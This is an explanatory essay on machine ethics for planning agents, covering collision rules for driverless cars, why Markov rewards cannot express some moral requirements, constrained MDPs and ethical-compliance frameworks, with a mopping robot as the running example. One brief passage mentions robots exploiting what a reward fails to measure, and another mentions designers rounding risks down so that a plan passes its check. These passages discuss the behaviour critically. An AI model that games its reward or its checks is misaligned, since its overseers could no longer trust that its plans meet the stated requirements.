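- The Rawlsian rule follows the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst off. It starts from the action with the most equal harms, then reduces the largest harm as far as it can without increasing anyone else's.
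- The utilitarian rule chooses the smallest total harm.
- The egalitarian rule weights the harms by their variance, so it penalises both large harms and large differences between people.

In the test, two pedestrians step into the road. The car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them and suddenly meets an oncoming vehicle. It hits a pedestrian under all three rules, but the expected harms and the speeds are different:

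| Rule | Change in speed chosen | Harm to pedestrians | Harm to the two vehicles | Total harm | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawlsian | None | 4.38 and 4.00 | 0.38 and 0.73 | 9.49 | 4.0 m/s |
| Utilitarian | Slow down | 3.90 and 0 | 0.36 and 0.69 | 4.96 | 3.1 m/s |
| Egalitarian | Speed up | 4.91 and 4.60 | 0.43 and 0.82 | 10.77 | 4.5 m/s |

The egalitarian rule made the car speed up even though it predicted that this would hit both pedestrians and that keeping the same speed would spare one of them. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection, because the rule makes people more equal by hurting someone who would otherwise have been safe. De Moura and colleagues suggest that a measure other than variance might work better.

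The totals aren't strictly comparable. The predicted harms differed under the three rules even for the same action, presumably because each prediction included the car's later choices under that rule. The speeds were also so low that the researchers gave everyone the same vulnerability factor, so the model treated a pedestrian as no more fragile than someone in a car.

Since the rules apply only when a collision is unavoidable, they don't affect how the car gets into that situation. In an earlier test, the car drove into a wall when it planned four steps ahead but avoided the collision when it planned five, although the longer plan took 802 seconds to compute instead of 60. Better planning might therefore prevent some dilemmas. De Moura and colleagues don't recommend any of the three rules, and say that future designs also need deontological rules because some actions may be unjustifiable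 even when they minimise harm.

### Why protecting the worst off is not a sum of rewards

Building the Rawlsian rule into the car's ordinary reward doesn't work, as a small example shows. Suppose the car can swerve left and cause 10 units of harm to Ann, swerve right and cause 10 units to Ben, or brake and cause 6 units to each of them. If we judge each option by the expected harm to whoever is worst off, braking is better than either swerve. But tossing a coin between left and right is better still, because it gives Ann and Ben an expected harm of 5 each.

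Let $L$, $R$ and $B$ be the rewards for swerving left, swerving right and braking. To match this ranking, they would have to satisfy

$$B > L, \qquad B > R, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}L + \tfrac{1}{2}R > B$$

This is impossible, because the average of two numbers can't be greater than a number that is larger than both.

One could object that the coin toss doesn't protect anybody, since either Ann or Ben still suffers 10 units of harm. If the designer cares about the harm that actually happens, rewards of -10, -10 and -6 give the right ranking. But this only works when all the harm happens at once. If Ann was hurt earlier, protecting the worst off may mean choosing the action that hurts Ben next. A reward for the present step can't reflect that unless the state keeps a running total of each person's harm, like the count of doughnuts each child has received.

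Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). They consider rules that rank policies by the expected total of each of several rewards, such as one for each person. If a single reward gives the same ranking as such a rule, then so does some weighted sum of the separate rewards. A single reward therefore can't express rules that protect the worst off, enforce a minimum or put one reward strictly ahead of another, except in trivial cases.

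Skalse and Abate compare this to a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose a group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A designer who uses one reward can choose whose harm gets more weight, but still adds up harms as a utilitarian does.

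### Requirements that no Markov reward can express

Some moral requirements apply to the combination of a robot's choices. Suppose a robot visits two patients each day and can make each visit short or long. Either length is fine as long as both patients get the same, so the two acceptable policies are to make both visits short or both long.

Let $y_S$ and $y_L$ be the rewards for a short and a long visit to the second patient. The first visit is the same in short-short and short-long, so short-short is better only if $y_S > y_L$. Likewise, long-long is better than long-short only if $y_L > y_S$. These conditions contradict each other, so no choice of rewards can make the two acceptable policies better than the two unacceptable ones.

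This is a version of a counterexample from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In the original, an agent has to take a different action in each of two states. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to specify a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking sequences of states and actions. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the result for acceptable policies as true of every finite environment. That is too strong, because with one state and two actions, a reward can express any choice of acceptable policies.

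Tasks that no reward can express are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. This happened more often as the acceptable policies became less alike.

As with promises, the designer can fix the problem by recording the length of the first visit in the state and penalising a second visit of a different length. The impossibility result therefore applies only to a particular choice of states.

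Abel and colleagues also describe a counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Under both policies, the mopping robot leaves the floor dirty, but if anyone fell, it would call for help at once under one policy and finish mopping first under the other. In the model nobody falls on a dirty floor, so both policies are worth 0, and no reward can make one worth more than the other. If we only care about what happens to people, this matters only when the model is wrong and someone does fall.

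### Finding a reward for one model

Despite these results, Skalse and Abate note that there is always a reward that makes a particular policy the best if the policy specifies a single action for each state. For example, the designer can give 1 point for every action the policy specifies and 0 for any other. This would keep the hospital robot in the room. However, the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing this reward, so the reward doesn't help to work out what the robot should do.

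Skalse and Abate therefore use a stricter test, in which the reward has to rank all policies correctly. They argue that learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters too. The weaker test may be enough for a model as small as the mopping example, where a planner can find the exact optimum.

Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that takes a list of acceptable policies and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each state is visited under the acceptable policies and under policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action. A linear program then searches for a reward that scores the acceptable policies above the others. In a simulated grid containing a fire, the acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the flames. The usual reward of +1 for reaching the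 goal and -1 for entering the fire didn't quite produce these policies, but the algorithm's reward did. A designer could run a check like this before adjusting penalties by hand.

A reward that works in one building may fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate find a similar problem with instructions about what the robot must remain *able* to do. Suppose the hospital robot must always have enough power to return to the charging station. In a building the designer knows, she can list the states where it has enough and penalise all the others. If a hallway closes and the route back becomes longer, her list is wrong. The penalty of 500 had the same weakness, since it worked for two later emergencies but not for three.

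### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Two of the axioms say that the person can compare any two options and that her preferences never form a cycle. The first is debatable, since it may be impossible to say how much justice is worth a given amount of mercy. The other three axioms conflict more directly with the moral views in this section.

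*Continuity* is the assumption that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If a clean floor is better than a dirty one, and a dirty floor is better than a death, there must be some chance of death at which mopping is exactly as good as leaving the floor dirty. With the mopping robot's rewards, that chance was 1 in 101. Someone who thinks no chance of death is worth a clean floor rejects continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describe such preferences, which need a list of rewards in order of priority. Refusing any chance of death is demanding in practice, because even asking before mopping leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of death.

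*Independence* is the condition that if two outcomes are equally good, a gamble between them is no better than either. Suppose two patients need the last dose of a medicine equally. Many people would rather toss a coin than choose who gets the dose, because the toss gives both patients a fair chance. That preference violates independence, and so does the rule that ranked the coin toss higher for Ann and Ben.

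Under the last axiom, *temporal indifference*, past events can't reverse the robot's preference between two possible futures. The rule about equal visits violates this axiom because the robot should prefer a long visit to the second patient if its visit to the first was long, and a short visit if the first was short.

Defenders of rewards can argue that the axioms are conditions of rationality, and that a requirement that violates them needs revising. This is more convincing for a refusal to accept any risk of death, which would stop the robot from doing almost anything, than for the coin toss for the last dose, which seems hard to call irrational.

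Rewards are also limited in how cautious they can make a robot. A cautious designer might prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average. Economists model this preference with a curve that gives less weight to each extra point. Skalse and Abate prove that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no new reward can apply such a curve to the totals of every possible sequence of steps. The mopping task avoids the problem because its episodes soon end and the designer can set the score for each ending separately.

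### What a reward number stands for

Even when a reward leads to the right action, it isn't obvious what the number means morally. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) address this using metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how ideas such as "right", "good" and "reason" are related. They ask which of these ideas a reward could represent.

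Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a reward can't represent rightness, because rewards come in degrees and rightness doesn't. They suggest calling an action right if it belongs to the best policy. A reward could represent goodness, but in only one respect, and an action can be good in one respect and bad in another. Going for a run, for example, is healthy but uncomfortable. A reward could instead represent a reason for or against an action. But there are often several reasons, of different kinds, and Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that reasons are just numbers that can always be added up.

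In one example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner sees a child drowning. She ought to save the child, but the promise still counts as a reason to go to dinner, which helps explain why she should apologise to her friend afterwards. In the hospital example, a reward of 900 for recharging and a penalty of 500 for leaving add up to 400. The same total could come from a favour that hurt nobody. If the robot keeps only the total, it cannot use it to explain to the patient's family what it gave up. The designer could store the two numbers separately, but the planner would still decide by the total.

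Knoks and Slavkovik hold that we can call a robot's behaviour moral only if we have a separate moral reward to judge it by. They apply this standard to three existing designs.

The first is "Cake or Death", a toy problem by David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman. An agent doesn't know whether the ethical action is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can ask before acting, and doing so has the highest expected reward. Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the separate ethical reward but object that maximising it on average is different from acting morally. They also find the moral theory odd, since killing three people is the best action in one of the possible states.

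Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues trained a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The program switches between a policy that maximises the game's score and one learned from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the reward behind the learned policy mixes game points with moral penalties, so there is no principled way to say which actions are moral.

Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use several rewards, each representing a different value, and rank them by importance. Knoks and Slavkovik think this is much better because it allows for different moral reasons. They mainly object that the ranking is the same in every situation, whereas a promise might matter more than someone's welfare in one case and less in another. The design also treats the robot's own achievement as an ethical value and can rank it above others, which would sometimes train the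 robot to act immorally.

The mopping robot fails Knoks and Slavkovik's test in the same way as Pac-Man, because its reward adds 10 points for a clean floor to penalties for injury and death. We can easily separate the two by counting only harm from falls. Asking and then mopping then has an expected score of $-0.002 \times 240 = -0.48$, while leaving the floor scores 0. If an action is right only when it belongs to the best policy under this moral reward, the robot should never mop. But most people would say that mopping after asking is permissible even though it isn't the safest option, so a moral reward also needs a standard for when a plan is good enough. Knoks and Slavkovik don't treat their test as decisive.

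### The objection from virtue ethics

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, criticise both rules and rewards. They argue that rules are brittle because someone has to write them in advance, and that rules don't give a robot lasting good habits. They say a single reward hides the trade-offs between values and encourages the robot to exploit whatever the reward fails to measure. They propose building robots with virtues instead, meaning dispositions such as honesty that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change.

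This suggests checking how the robot would act under different reward weights, as well as how it usually acts. The mopping robot asks before mopping, but asking is worth only 2.5 points more than mopping immediately. If the penalty for asking rose from 2 points to 5, the robot would stop asking, even though the person would be just as likely to slip as before. On Ghasemi and Crowley's view, the robot's asking never came from a habit of being considerate.

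Some sensitivity to the downsides of asking is reasonable, however. If the person were asleep, waking her to ask about the kitchen floor would be inconsiderate. A virtuous person knows when a question is worth the trouble, so a robot that always asked would also fail the test. To use the test, designers need to decide which changes in incentives should affect the robot's behaviour.

One of the methods Ghasemi and Crowley recommend starts with a policy that represents virtuous behaviour. The robot then maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from that policy:

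$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the robot's action probabilities are from the virtuous policy's, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters. Other researchers had earlier run an experiment inspired by the game *Papers, Please*, in which the agent chose the honest action more often as $\lambda$ increased. That experiment used a highly simplified setting with one agent, and Ghasemi and Crowley report no tests of their own proposals.

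This penalty depends on the robot's whole pattern of choices, so it can distinguish between policies in ways that an ordinary reward can't. But $\lambda$ still sets a trade-off between the penalty and reward. For any fixed value, a large enough reward can draw the robot away from the virtuous policy, just as a third emergency drew the hospital robot away from its patient. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether designers can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to one number, and suggest that if designers can't, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning.

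## Limiting harm with constraints on the plan

A designer who doesn't want to assign a numerical penalty to falls can leave them out of the reward and limit them instead. The planner then searches for the policy that does the job best within that limit. Baum and colleagues wanted constraints of this kind for their hospital robot, whose penalty for leaving a dying patient failed to keep it there when the expected number of later emergencies was high enough. Removing "leave" from the available actions would keep the robot with the patient regardless of that number.

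The model is a *constrained MDP*. It has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, a task reward $R$ that scores only the robot's job, and a separate cost $C$ that counts harm:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le k$$

The limit $k$ applies to the expected harm over all possible runs, not to the harm in each run. A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit. Discounting the cost would make a later fall count less toward the limit than an earlier one, so the mopping example discounts neither sum.

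### A limit on falls for the mopping robot

With the task reward alone, the three actions get the same scores as they did from the short-sighted robot: 9.8 for mopping now, 7.98 for asking first and 0 for leaving the floor. Without the penalties for injury and death, the robot also has no reason to call for help after a fall, because finishing the floor still earns 10 points and calling earns nothing. We therefore remove "finish mopping" from the state "fallen", so the robot always calls at once.

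Now let the limit be 0.005, or one fall in 200 moppings. Mopping without asking has a 0.02 chance of a fall, which is too high. Asking first has a 0.002 chance, which leaves some of the limit unused, and the best policy uses it. If the robot mops without asking with probability $m$ and asks otherwise, it reaches the limit when

$$0.02m + 0.002(1 - m) = 0.005, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The robot skips the question with probability $\tfrac{1}{6}$, so the policy's expected value is $\tfrac{1}{6} \times 9.8 + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 7.98 = 8.28$. The planner can find this policy by adding the limit as a constraint to the linear program for occupancy measures.

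An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that picks a single action in each state, but a constrained one may require a policy that chooses randomly between actions in some states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ limits, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. With one limit, the mopping robot needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

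### Tossing a coin over someone's safety

One could defend the coin toss by looking at the resident's risk before the toss, when her chance of falling is 0.005. Nobody who accepted the limit could object to a quick-drying fluid that gave her exactly that chance every evening, and the coin toss gives her the same chance.

Tossing a coin keeps the average risk acceptable, but on one evening in six the robot knowingly exposes her to a 0.02 chance of a fall, four times the limit, when it could have asked her a question. The acceptable average would be little comfort to her if she slipped. A coin toss seemed fair for the last dose of a medicine because two patients had an equal claim to it. That reason doesn't apply in the kitchen, where nobody else has a claim that competes with hers.

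The average may also be wrong. A resident whose robot usually asks will learn to expect a dry floor when it doesn't, so on the sixth evening she may walk in less carefully than someone whose robot never asks. The model leaves this out because it uses the same 0.02 whatever she expects.

In clinical trials, doctors randomise decisions about people's health because they don't yet know which treatment is better, and randomising helps them find out. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses constrained MDPs to design such trials, keeping the probability of assigning a treatment between two fixed bounds. The mopping robot doesn't have this reason to randomise, because asking is already known to be safer.

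Outside trials, people who make medical decisions often prefer a slightly worse policy that doesn't randomise, according to *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022). In most of its test problems the loss was negligible, though some policies did substantially worse. Without randomising, the mopping robot can satisfy the limit only by always asking or always leaving the floor alone. Asking is better, with a value of 7.98, which is 0.30 points less than with randomising. This seems a small loss in exchange for behaviour the resident can predict. If she gets tired of the question, the designer can let the robot skip it on evenings when she has already gone to bed.

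A designer can also rule out the coin toss by strengthening the limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) requires the limit to hold again at every step, whatever has happened so far. A random policy then passes only if every plan it might pick passes by itself, and mopping without asking does not. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further and requires the running total of the limited quantity to stay within the limit at every moment of every run. For any random policy that meets this requirement, there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. The requirement makes sense for a fuel tank, but if the limit is on falls, any value below one would forbid even the smallest chance of a fall.

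Avoiding randomness makes the computation harder. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a driverless car that changes lanes at random. The paper notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for most popular kinds of limit, which roughly means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to stay fast as the model grows. It also proves that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal deterministic policy in polynomial time. The mopping robot's designer has only three actions to compare, so this difficulty doesn't matter there.

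### The price implied by a limit

A limit appears to spare the designer from deciding how many clean floors a fall is worth. But relaxing the limit slightly lets the robot skip more questions, and we can calculate how much task reward it gains for each extra fall:

$$\frac{9.8 - 7.98}{0.02 - 0.002} \approx 101 \text{ points per fall}$$

If we put falls back into the reward with a penalty of 101.1 each, mopping now and asking first would both be worth about 7.78. The planner would be indifferent between them, and the limit would only determine how often it chose each. Altman shows more generally in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, the linear programs for the two forms of the problem have the same best value. In the example, adding the penalty for the 0.005 falls the limit allows back to the robot's value of 7.78 gives $7.78 +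 101.1 \times 0.005 = 8.28$.

Every limit that affects the plan has a price of this kind:

| Limit on the chance of a fall | Best policy | Task value | Implied price of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.02 | Mop now | 9.8 | 0 |
| 0.005 | Mop now 1 time in 6, otherwise ask | 8.28 | 101 |
| 0.001 | Ask half the time, otherwise leave the floor | 3.99 | 3,990 |
| 0 | Leave the floor | 0 | At least 3,990 |

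The prices of 101 and 3,990 are the same switching points we found by changing the loss from a fall. Almost identical limits can imply very different prices. A limit of 0.0021 implies a price of 101, while 0.0019 implies 3,990, and it's hard to imagine a reason to prefer one limit to the other. A designer should therefore calculate the price before settling on a limit. The penalties used earlier made a fall as bad as losing 240 points, so anyone who accepted them should find a limit of 0.005 too loose.

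The limit still differs from a fixed penalty in that it holds the risk steady when circumstances change. With a penalty of 240 points for a fall, raising the penalty for asking from 2 points to 5 was enough to make the robot stop asking. With the limit, the robot still asks five times out of six after the same change, and her chance of falling stays at 0.005, while the implied penalty for a fall rises to 268 points. I expect most people to have a clearer opinion about one fall in 200 moppings than about a penalty of 101 points, which is a reason to specify the risk.

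A consequentialist will object that separate limits can allow more falls than necessary, which is correct if all falls are equally bad. Suppose the limit on mopping implies a penalty of 101 per fall, and the limit on leaving laundry on the stairs implies 4,000. The designer could tighten the first limit and loosen the second, and get fewer falls for the same amount of housework. One limit on the total number of falls from all the robot's work would avoid this problem, but it would also let the robot make the stairs much more dangerous as long as the kitchen became safer.

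### Forbidding any chance of a fall

A limit of 0 is the obvious choice for someone who thinks a clean floor is never worth a broken hip, but it stops the robot from ever mopping. Mopping and asking both carry some chance of a fall, so the only policy that meets the limit is to leave the floor dirty.

Even this depends on the model's assumption that nobody slips on a dirty floor. If the grease causes a fall with probability 0.0005, every action carries some risk and no policy meets the limit. With a limit of 0.005, the same change would not affect the plan.

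A rule of zero risk therefore gives designers an incentive to round small risks down. If the planner finds no policy that passes, the designer can get one through by rounding 0.0005 down to 0, which makes the kitchen no safer. The designer could instead forbid only the falls that the robot adds to those that would have happened anyway. Leaving the floor alone adds none and asking adds 0.0015, so inaction passes without rounding, but it is still the only option that passes.

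### Separating the task from the ethics

Svegliato and colleagues turn the idea of a constraint into a general design for ethical robots. The design has three parts:

- The *task model* is an MDP whose reward scores only the job. It is deliberately amoral.
- The *ethical context* holds the information needed to judge the robot's behaviour, such as a list of forbidden states.
- The *moral principle* $\rho$ is a test that uses this information to class each policy as moral or immoral.

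The planner then solves

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

For the mopping robot, the task model consists of the table of probabilities and the reward for clean floors. The ethical context could be a maximum fall probability of 0.005, and the moral principle would check whether a policy exceeds it. To compute the plan, Svegliato and colleagues rewrite the moral principle as a condition on occupancy measures. Linear programming can solve the problem if that condition is linear. If no policy satisfies the principle, they call the system *unrealizable* and advise the developer to reconsider the moral implications of building it.

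They define the *price of morality* as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best moral policy:

$$\psi = \max_s \left| V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s) \right|$$

If the mopping robot must always ask, it loses $9.8 - 7.98 = 1.82$ points, or 19% of the task value. The percentage depends on where the designer set zero on the scoring scale. If every outcome scored 10 points more, the robot would behave the same way and still lose 1.82 points, but that would be only 9% of the task value.

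### Three moral principles and the theories behind them

Svegliato and colleagues offer three moral principles, each modelled on an ethical theory. They acknowledge that the principles are simplifications, and applying them to the mopping robot shows to what extent.

*Forbidden states* stand in for divine command theory, which holds that an action is right or wrong because God commands or forbids it. For a set $F$ of forbidden states, a policy passes if it never risks entering one:

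$$\rho_F(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S,\, f \in F} \left( P(f \mid s, \pi(s)) = 0 \right)$$

The symbol $\bigwedge$ means that the condition must hold for every combination. Forbidding "fallen" gives the zero limit from before. If the designer forbids "dead" instead, every policy fails, including leaving the floor, because the formula also covers what the robot would do in "fallen", where even calling at once carries a 0.05 chance of death. The planner solves a different version, which multiplies each probability by the occupancy measure. This version ignores states the robot never reaches, so leaving the floor passes. Little in either version is specific to religious ethics, and a deontologist could use the same list. The principle also represents only what God forbids and leaves out what God commands.

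*Duties with a tolerance* represent the theory of prima facie duties, which W. D. Ross proposed in 1930. On his view, we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and they can conflict. In the formal version, neglecting a duty $\delta$ in a state $s$ adds a penalty $\phi(\delta, s)$, and a policy passes if its expected total stays within a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\rho_\Delta(\pi) = \left( \sum_{s} d(s)\, J^{\pi}(s) \le \tau \right)$$

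$$J^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \left[ \sum_{\delta \in \Delta_{s'}} \phi(\delta, s') + J^{\pi}(s') \right]$$

Here $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties the robot neglects in state $s'$. If the only duty is to prevent falls, with a penalty of 1 for each fall, this is the constrained MDP we started with. With more duties, the penalties determine how much each duty weighs against the others. Ross thought that no formula could set these weights and that people have to judge each case. He also held that a duty may be neglected only for a weightier duty, whereas the tolerance lets the robot neglect one to finish its job sooner.

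*Moral exemplars* represent virtue ethics. The designer records a set $\mathcal{M}$ of trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, from someone who behaves well. A policy passes if, in every state, it takes an action that an exemplar took in that state:

$$\rho_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S} \alpha(s, \pi(s))$$

where $\alpha(s,a)$ is true if the pair $(s,a)$ appears somewhere in $\mathcal{M}$. Suppose the exemplar asks, mops and leaves, and nobody falls. The robot cannot copy her, because asking and mopping leads to "fallen" with probability 0.002, and the exemplar never showed what to do there. The designer would have to add a demonstration of someone falling and the exemplar calling for help. A virtuous person knows what to do when something new happens, and this is exactly what the principle leaves out.

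### The driving results

Svegliato and colleagues tested the principles on a simulated car crossing a city with streets, county roads and highways. On each road, the car sees light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 or heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then drives 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. The task reward counts only time. Without a moral principle, the car takes the shortest route at high speed. The price of morality for three trips was:

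| Principle and setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid high speed | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also forbid normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Cautious exemplars | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Cautious exemplars who also avoid highways and student areas | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

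The range from 7.15% to 94.43% mostly reflects the settings rather than differences between the ethical theories. Forbidding both kinds of fast driving reduces the plan's performance by exactly the same amount as following the cautious exemplars, because the exemplars drive at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic, the fastest speeds that the longer list of forbidden states allows. Divine command theory and virtue ethics lead to the same trip here because the developers gave them, in effect, the same speed limits.

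The largest loss in performance, on the second trip, came from detours around the highways and the places with many students. This doesn't fit the formula, which requires a policy to match only one exemplar in each state, so adding exemplars should give the car more freedom and reduce the loss. The loss grew, presumably because the researchers used only trajectories that were cautious and also avoided those places.

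With a tolerance of 9, the car used up its allowance much as the mopping robot did. On the first road of one trip, it drove at high speed with some probability when traffic was light, and at normal speed when traffic was heavy. It then drove carefully the rest of the way. The pedestrians on the first road faced the extra danger, and nothing in the principle justifies putting it on them in particular.

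### Editing rewards against setting limits

Svegliato and colleagues also ran a study with seven experts in planning and robotics who had used MDPs but had no background in ethics. Each expert enforced the same requirements on the car twice, in a random order, once by editing the reward and once by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance. The car could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic, and it could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average.

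With the duties, every policy was optimal and broke the rule exactly once. Most of the policies from edited rewards failed. Some were faster but broke the rule more than once, and others were slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with the duties and 45 minutes with the rewards.

The difference in times is weak evidence, because an average of 21 minutes over seven people totals 147 minutes, and one person who got badly stuck could account for all of it. The difference in errors is more convincing, but the task favoured the new method because "at most once on average" is already a limit on an expected number, so the experts could enter it almost directly. Someone editing the reward has to find a penalty by trial and error, and the behaviour jumps as the penalty changes. The mopping robot's designer would have the same trouble finding a penalty that gives a chance of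 exactly 0.005, because the chance drops straight from 0.02 to 0.002.

The study therefore supports only the conclusion that people who already have a limit in mind should enter it as a constraint. The experts didn't have to decide what the car ought to do, which is usually harder. Svegliato and colleagues say that their method doesn't replace this decision and that a system is only as good as its model and ethical context. They suggest that developers document the moral requirements so that owners can learn from the manual if, for example, their car takes account of pedestrians but not wildlife.

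### Constraints that count other people's welfare

None of the three principles asks how well anyone's life is going. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, extend the design to theories that do. The *moral community* is the set of individuals whose welfare matters to the decision. The designer gives each member a set of states and a value function, and the robot needs to know how its actions change the members' states. The researchers then define three more principles, each with a tolerance $\tau$:

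- The *Golden Rule* principle allows an action only if it lowers no member's expected value by more than $\tau$.
- The *act utilitarian* principle allows an action only if the members' total expected value is within $\tau$ of the highest total any action could achieve.
- The *veil of ignorance* principle hides some features of the situation, such as which lane a car is in. Where two situations differ only in hidden features, the robot's value must be within $\tau$ of the other member's.

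For the mopping robot, suppose the resident is the only member and a fall is worth -240 to her. Compared with leaving the floor unmopped, asking first lowers her expected welfare by $0.002 \times 240 = 0.48$, and mopping at once lowers it by 4.8. Under the Golden Rule principle, any tolerance from 0.48 up to 4.8 makes the robot ask. But the designer must again put a number on a fall and choose a tolerance in the same units.

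Nashed and colleagues tried the principles on cars merging from two lanes into one. A car with the right of way can let another car in or drive on, and each time step before it merges costs one point. Without a principle, it always drives on. The effect of each principle depended on the tolerance:

| Principle | No policy passes | Always lets others in | Sometimes lets others in | Always drives on |
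|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian | Never | Below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
| Golden Rule | Never | Never | Below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with a risk of accidents | Below 0.50 | Never | Never | 0.50 and above |
| Veil of ignorance, lane hidden | Below 1.69 | Never | Never | 1.69 and above |

The act utilitarian principle always permits at least one action, because some action must have the highest total utility. The Golden Rule principle can rule out every option, which Nashed and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to stop and reconsider whether a machine should be doing the job. Among deterministic policies, the veil of ignorance principle either ruled out every policy or left the car driving exactly as it would have without any ethical constraints.

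The match with the theories is again loose. The Golden Rule is to treat others as you would want them to treat you, but the formula only limits how much the car may harm them. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally, including the agent's own, but the community in this test contained only the other vehicles.

The researchers also checked the model by replacing the car's information about how its moves affect other cars with uniform guesses. The result was more worrying, because the car then drove on at every tolerance under both the Golden Rule and act utilitarian principles. The constraint was still in the program and every policy satisfied it, so a developer who checked only whether the robot satisfied its moral principle would have seen nothing wrong.

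Nashed and colleagues don't think AI researchers can supply this information alone. They want developers to meet the people a system affects, perhaps with social scientists as mediators, and they doubt that large online surveys are specific enough to help. In the mopping robot example, developers might learn from even one such meeting that a neighbour comes in through the kitchen.

### Obligations written in logic

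Some obligations are about the order of events, which is awkward to express as a total. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) gives the example of a home care robot that helps a woman shower, makes breakfast and reminds her to take her medicine. The fastest order of these tasks may not be the right one. On most days breakfast should follow the shower, the medicine should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and she should be free to linger over her coffee.

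They write such requirements in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. A formula states that the agent ought to see to it that something holds, and that "something" can include a probability. For the mopping robot, it could be

$$P_{\ge 0.995}\left(\neg \text{fallen} \;\, \mathcal{U} \;\, \text{finished}\right)$$

This requires a probability of at least 0.995 that nobody falls before the job is finished, where deciding to leave the floor counts as finishing. It expresses the 0.005 limit on the probability of a fall in a different notation.

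The algorithm is a variation on policy iteration. It starts from a policy that satisfies the formula. At each state, it works out which actions would keep the probability high enough, and switches to the one with the highest value if it improves on the current one. Starting from "leave the floor", the mopping robot would reject mopping now, because its probability of 0.98 is too low, and switch to asking, which has a probability of 0.998. No further change helps, so the algorithm stops there, with a value of 7.98.

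Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm always ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and can't be improved by any single change. But reaching a better policy may require two changes at once. For example, the robot described earlier must give two patients visits of the same length. If the algorithm starts with two short visits and two long ones would be better, it can't switch to them one change at a time, because lengthening either visit alone breaks the rule.

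This happened in their tests, which used one model with four states and another with six. In the six-state model, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03 when the best was worth 78.71. Letting it try random actions helped somewhat, but on a harder formula the best setting reached the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas knew the optimum because a computer can check every policy in models this small. The results give little reason to expect good plans in a real house, although any plan the algorithm does produce should satisfy the obligation as far as the model is accurate.

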